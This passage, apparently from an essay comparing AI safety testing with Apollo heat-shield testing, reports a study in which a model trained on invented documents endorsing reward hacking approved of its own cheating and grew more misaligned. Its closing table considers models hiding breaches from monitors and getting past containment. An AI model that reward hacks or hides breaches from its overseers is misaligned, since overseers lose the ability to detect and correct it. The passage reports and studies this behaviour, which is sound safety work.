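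Jose and Stastny found another way for a test to mislead. They tried to keep a model from becoming misaligned when it learned reward hacking by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then expressed this view when questioned, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But when it later learned reward hacking, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. The model had passed every test of whether it held the belief, but those tests did not predict how further training would affect it.

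### Parts that developers can test separately

A safeguard classifier avoids most of these side effects because adding one doesn't change the model's weights. If the classifier lets a request and its answer through, the user gets what the model would have written without it. Developers can therefore test the classifier largely on its own, by counting the exchanges it wrongly blocks and the known attacks it misses.

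Physical parts affect each other too. Gas from the blunt end of Apollo 4's shield probably changed the airflow over the cone, and on Apollo 6 the rocket's structure and propellant pipes made each other shake. But heat, gas and vibration can pass between parts only by a limited number of routes, which engineers can look for and measure. In an AI model, almost any task may use weights that training has changed, and researchers are only beginning to learn how to predict which tasks a given change will affect.

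### Copies, repeated trials and records

AI developers can partly make up for this because they can copy a model exactly, so a trial can examine the same weights that customers will use. Heat shields vary more. Workers filled Apollo's by hand, and Orion's second shield was less permeable than its first. A trial of the weights may still miss a fault in the instructions or software around them, as xAI's tests of Grok apparently did. Exact copying also gives every user any fault in the weights.

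Repeated trials of AI models are also cheap. Angell and colleagues collected more than 3 million answers from each model in their main experiment, while a single extra Saturn V test would have cost NASA about $280 million. Developers can also repeat a whole training procedure with one step changed, which NASA could not do with the Apollo 4 flight. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to match Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

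Companies can also keep records of real use and check their forecasts against them. OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see this evidence because users' conversations are private, so they may have to trust the company's account of how accurate its forecasts were.

### When a release cannot be reversed

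A company can often withdraw a faulty update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This makes it reasonable to release a low-stakes change on weaker evidence if somebody will notice a failure quickly. At 3,000 failures a day, an update withdrawn after five days would cause 15,000 failures. If each one wasted a few minutes of a user's time, the company could accept that risk in return for learning sooner.

A company that has published a model's weights does not have this option. Other people can also remove the model's safety training or run it without the company's classifiers. A company that plans to publish weights therefore needs better evidence before release, including evidence about how the model behaves after others have altered it.

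A rollback does not undo a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Developers need to limit the damage from the first such failure, because even a fast rollback may not help.

### What a low-stakes trial can show about each measure

A small trial is most informative about measures that developers can test separately from the model, and least informative about changes to the model's weights.

| Safety measure | What a low-stakes trial can show | What it leaves uncertain |
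|---|---|---|
| Further training | Whether the intended behaviour improved in the kinds of use tested | Behaviour in other kinds of use, especially agent tasks, and faults that need a particular cue |
| Classifier that reads text | Wrongful blocks, cost and resistance to known attacks, often for more than one model | New attacks, and how much harm a missed attack does on a more capable model |
| Probe inside a model | The same, for that model | Whether the new probe that the next model needs will work as well |
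| System prompt | Whether the model usually follows the instructions, and any obvious bad effects | Unusual requests, and later changes to the model or the software around it |
| Access rule | Whether identity checks work and how many legitimate users they turn away | What happens if an approved user or a stolen account misuses the model, and whether the model is safe for the public |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Whether a deliberate, harmless breach sets off the alarm and stops the model | Whether the monitor notices a breach that a more capable model tries to hide |
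| Containment | Faults that a simple program or weak model can expose | Whether the barriers hold against a model better at finding gaps |
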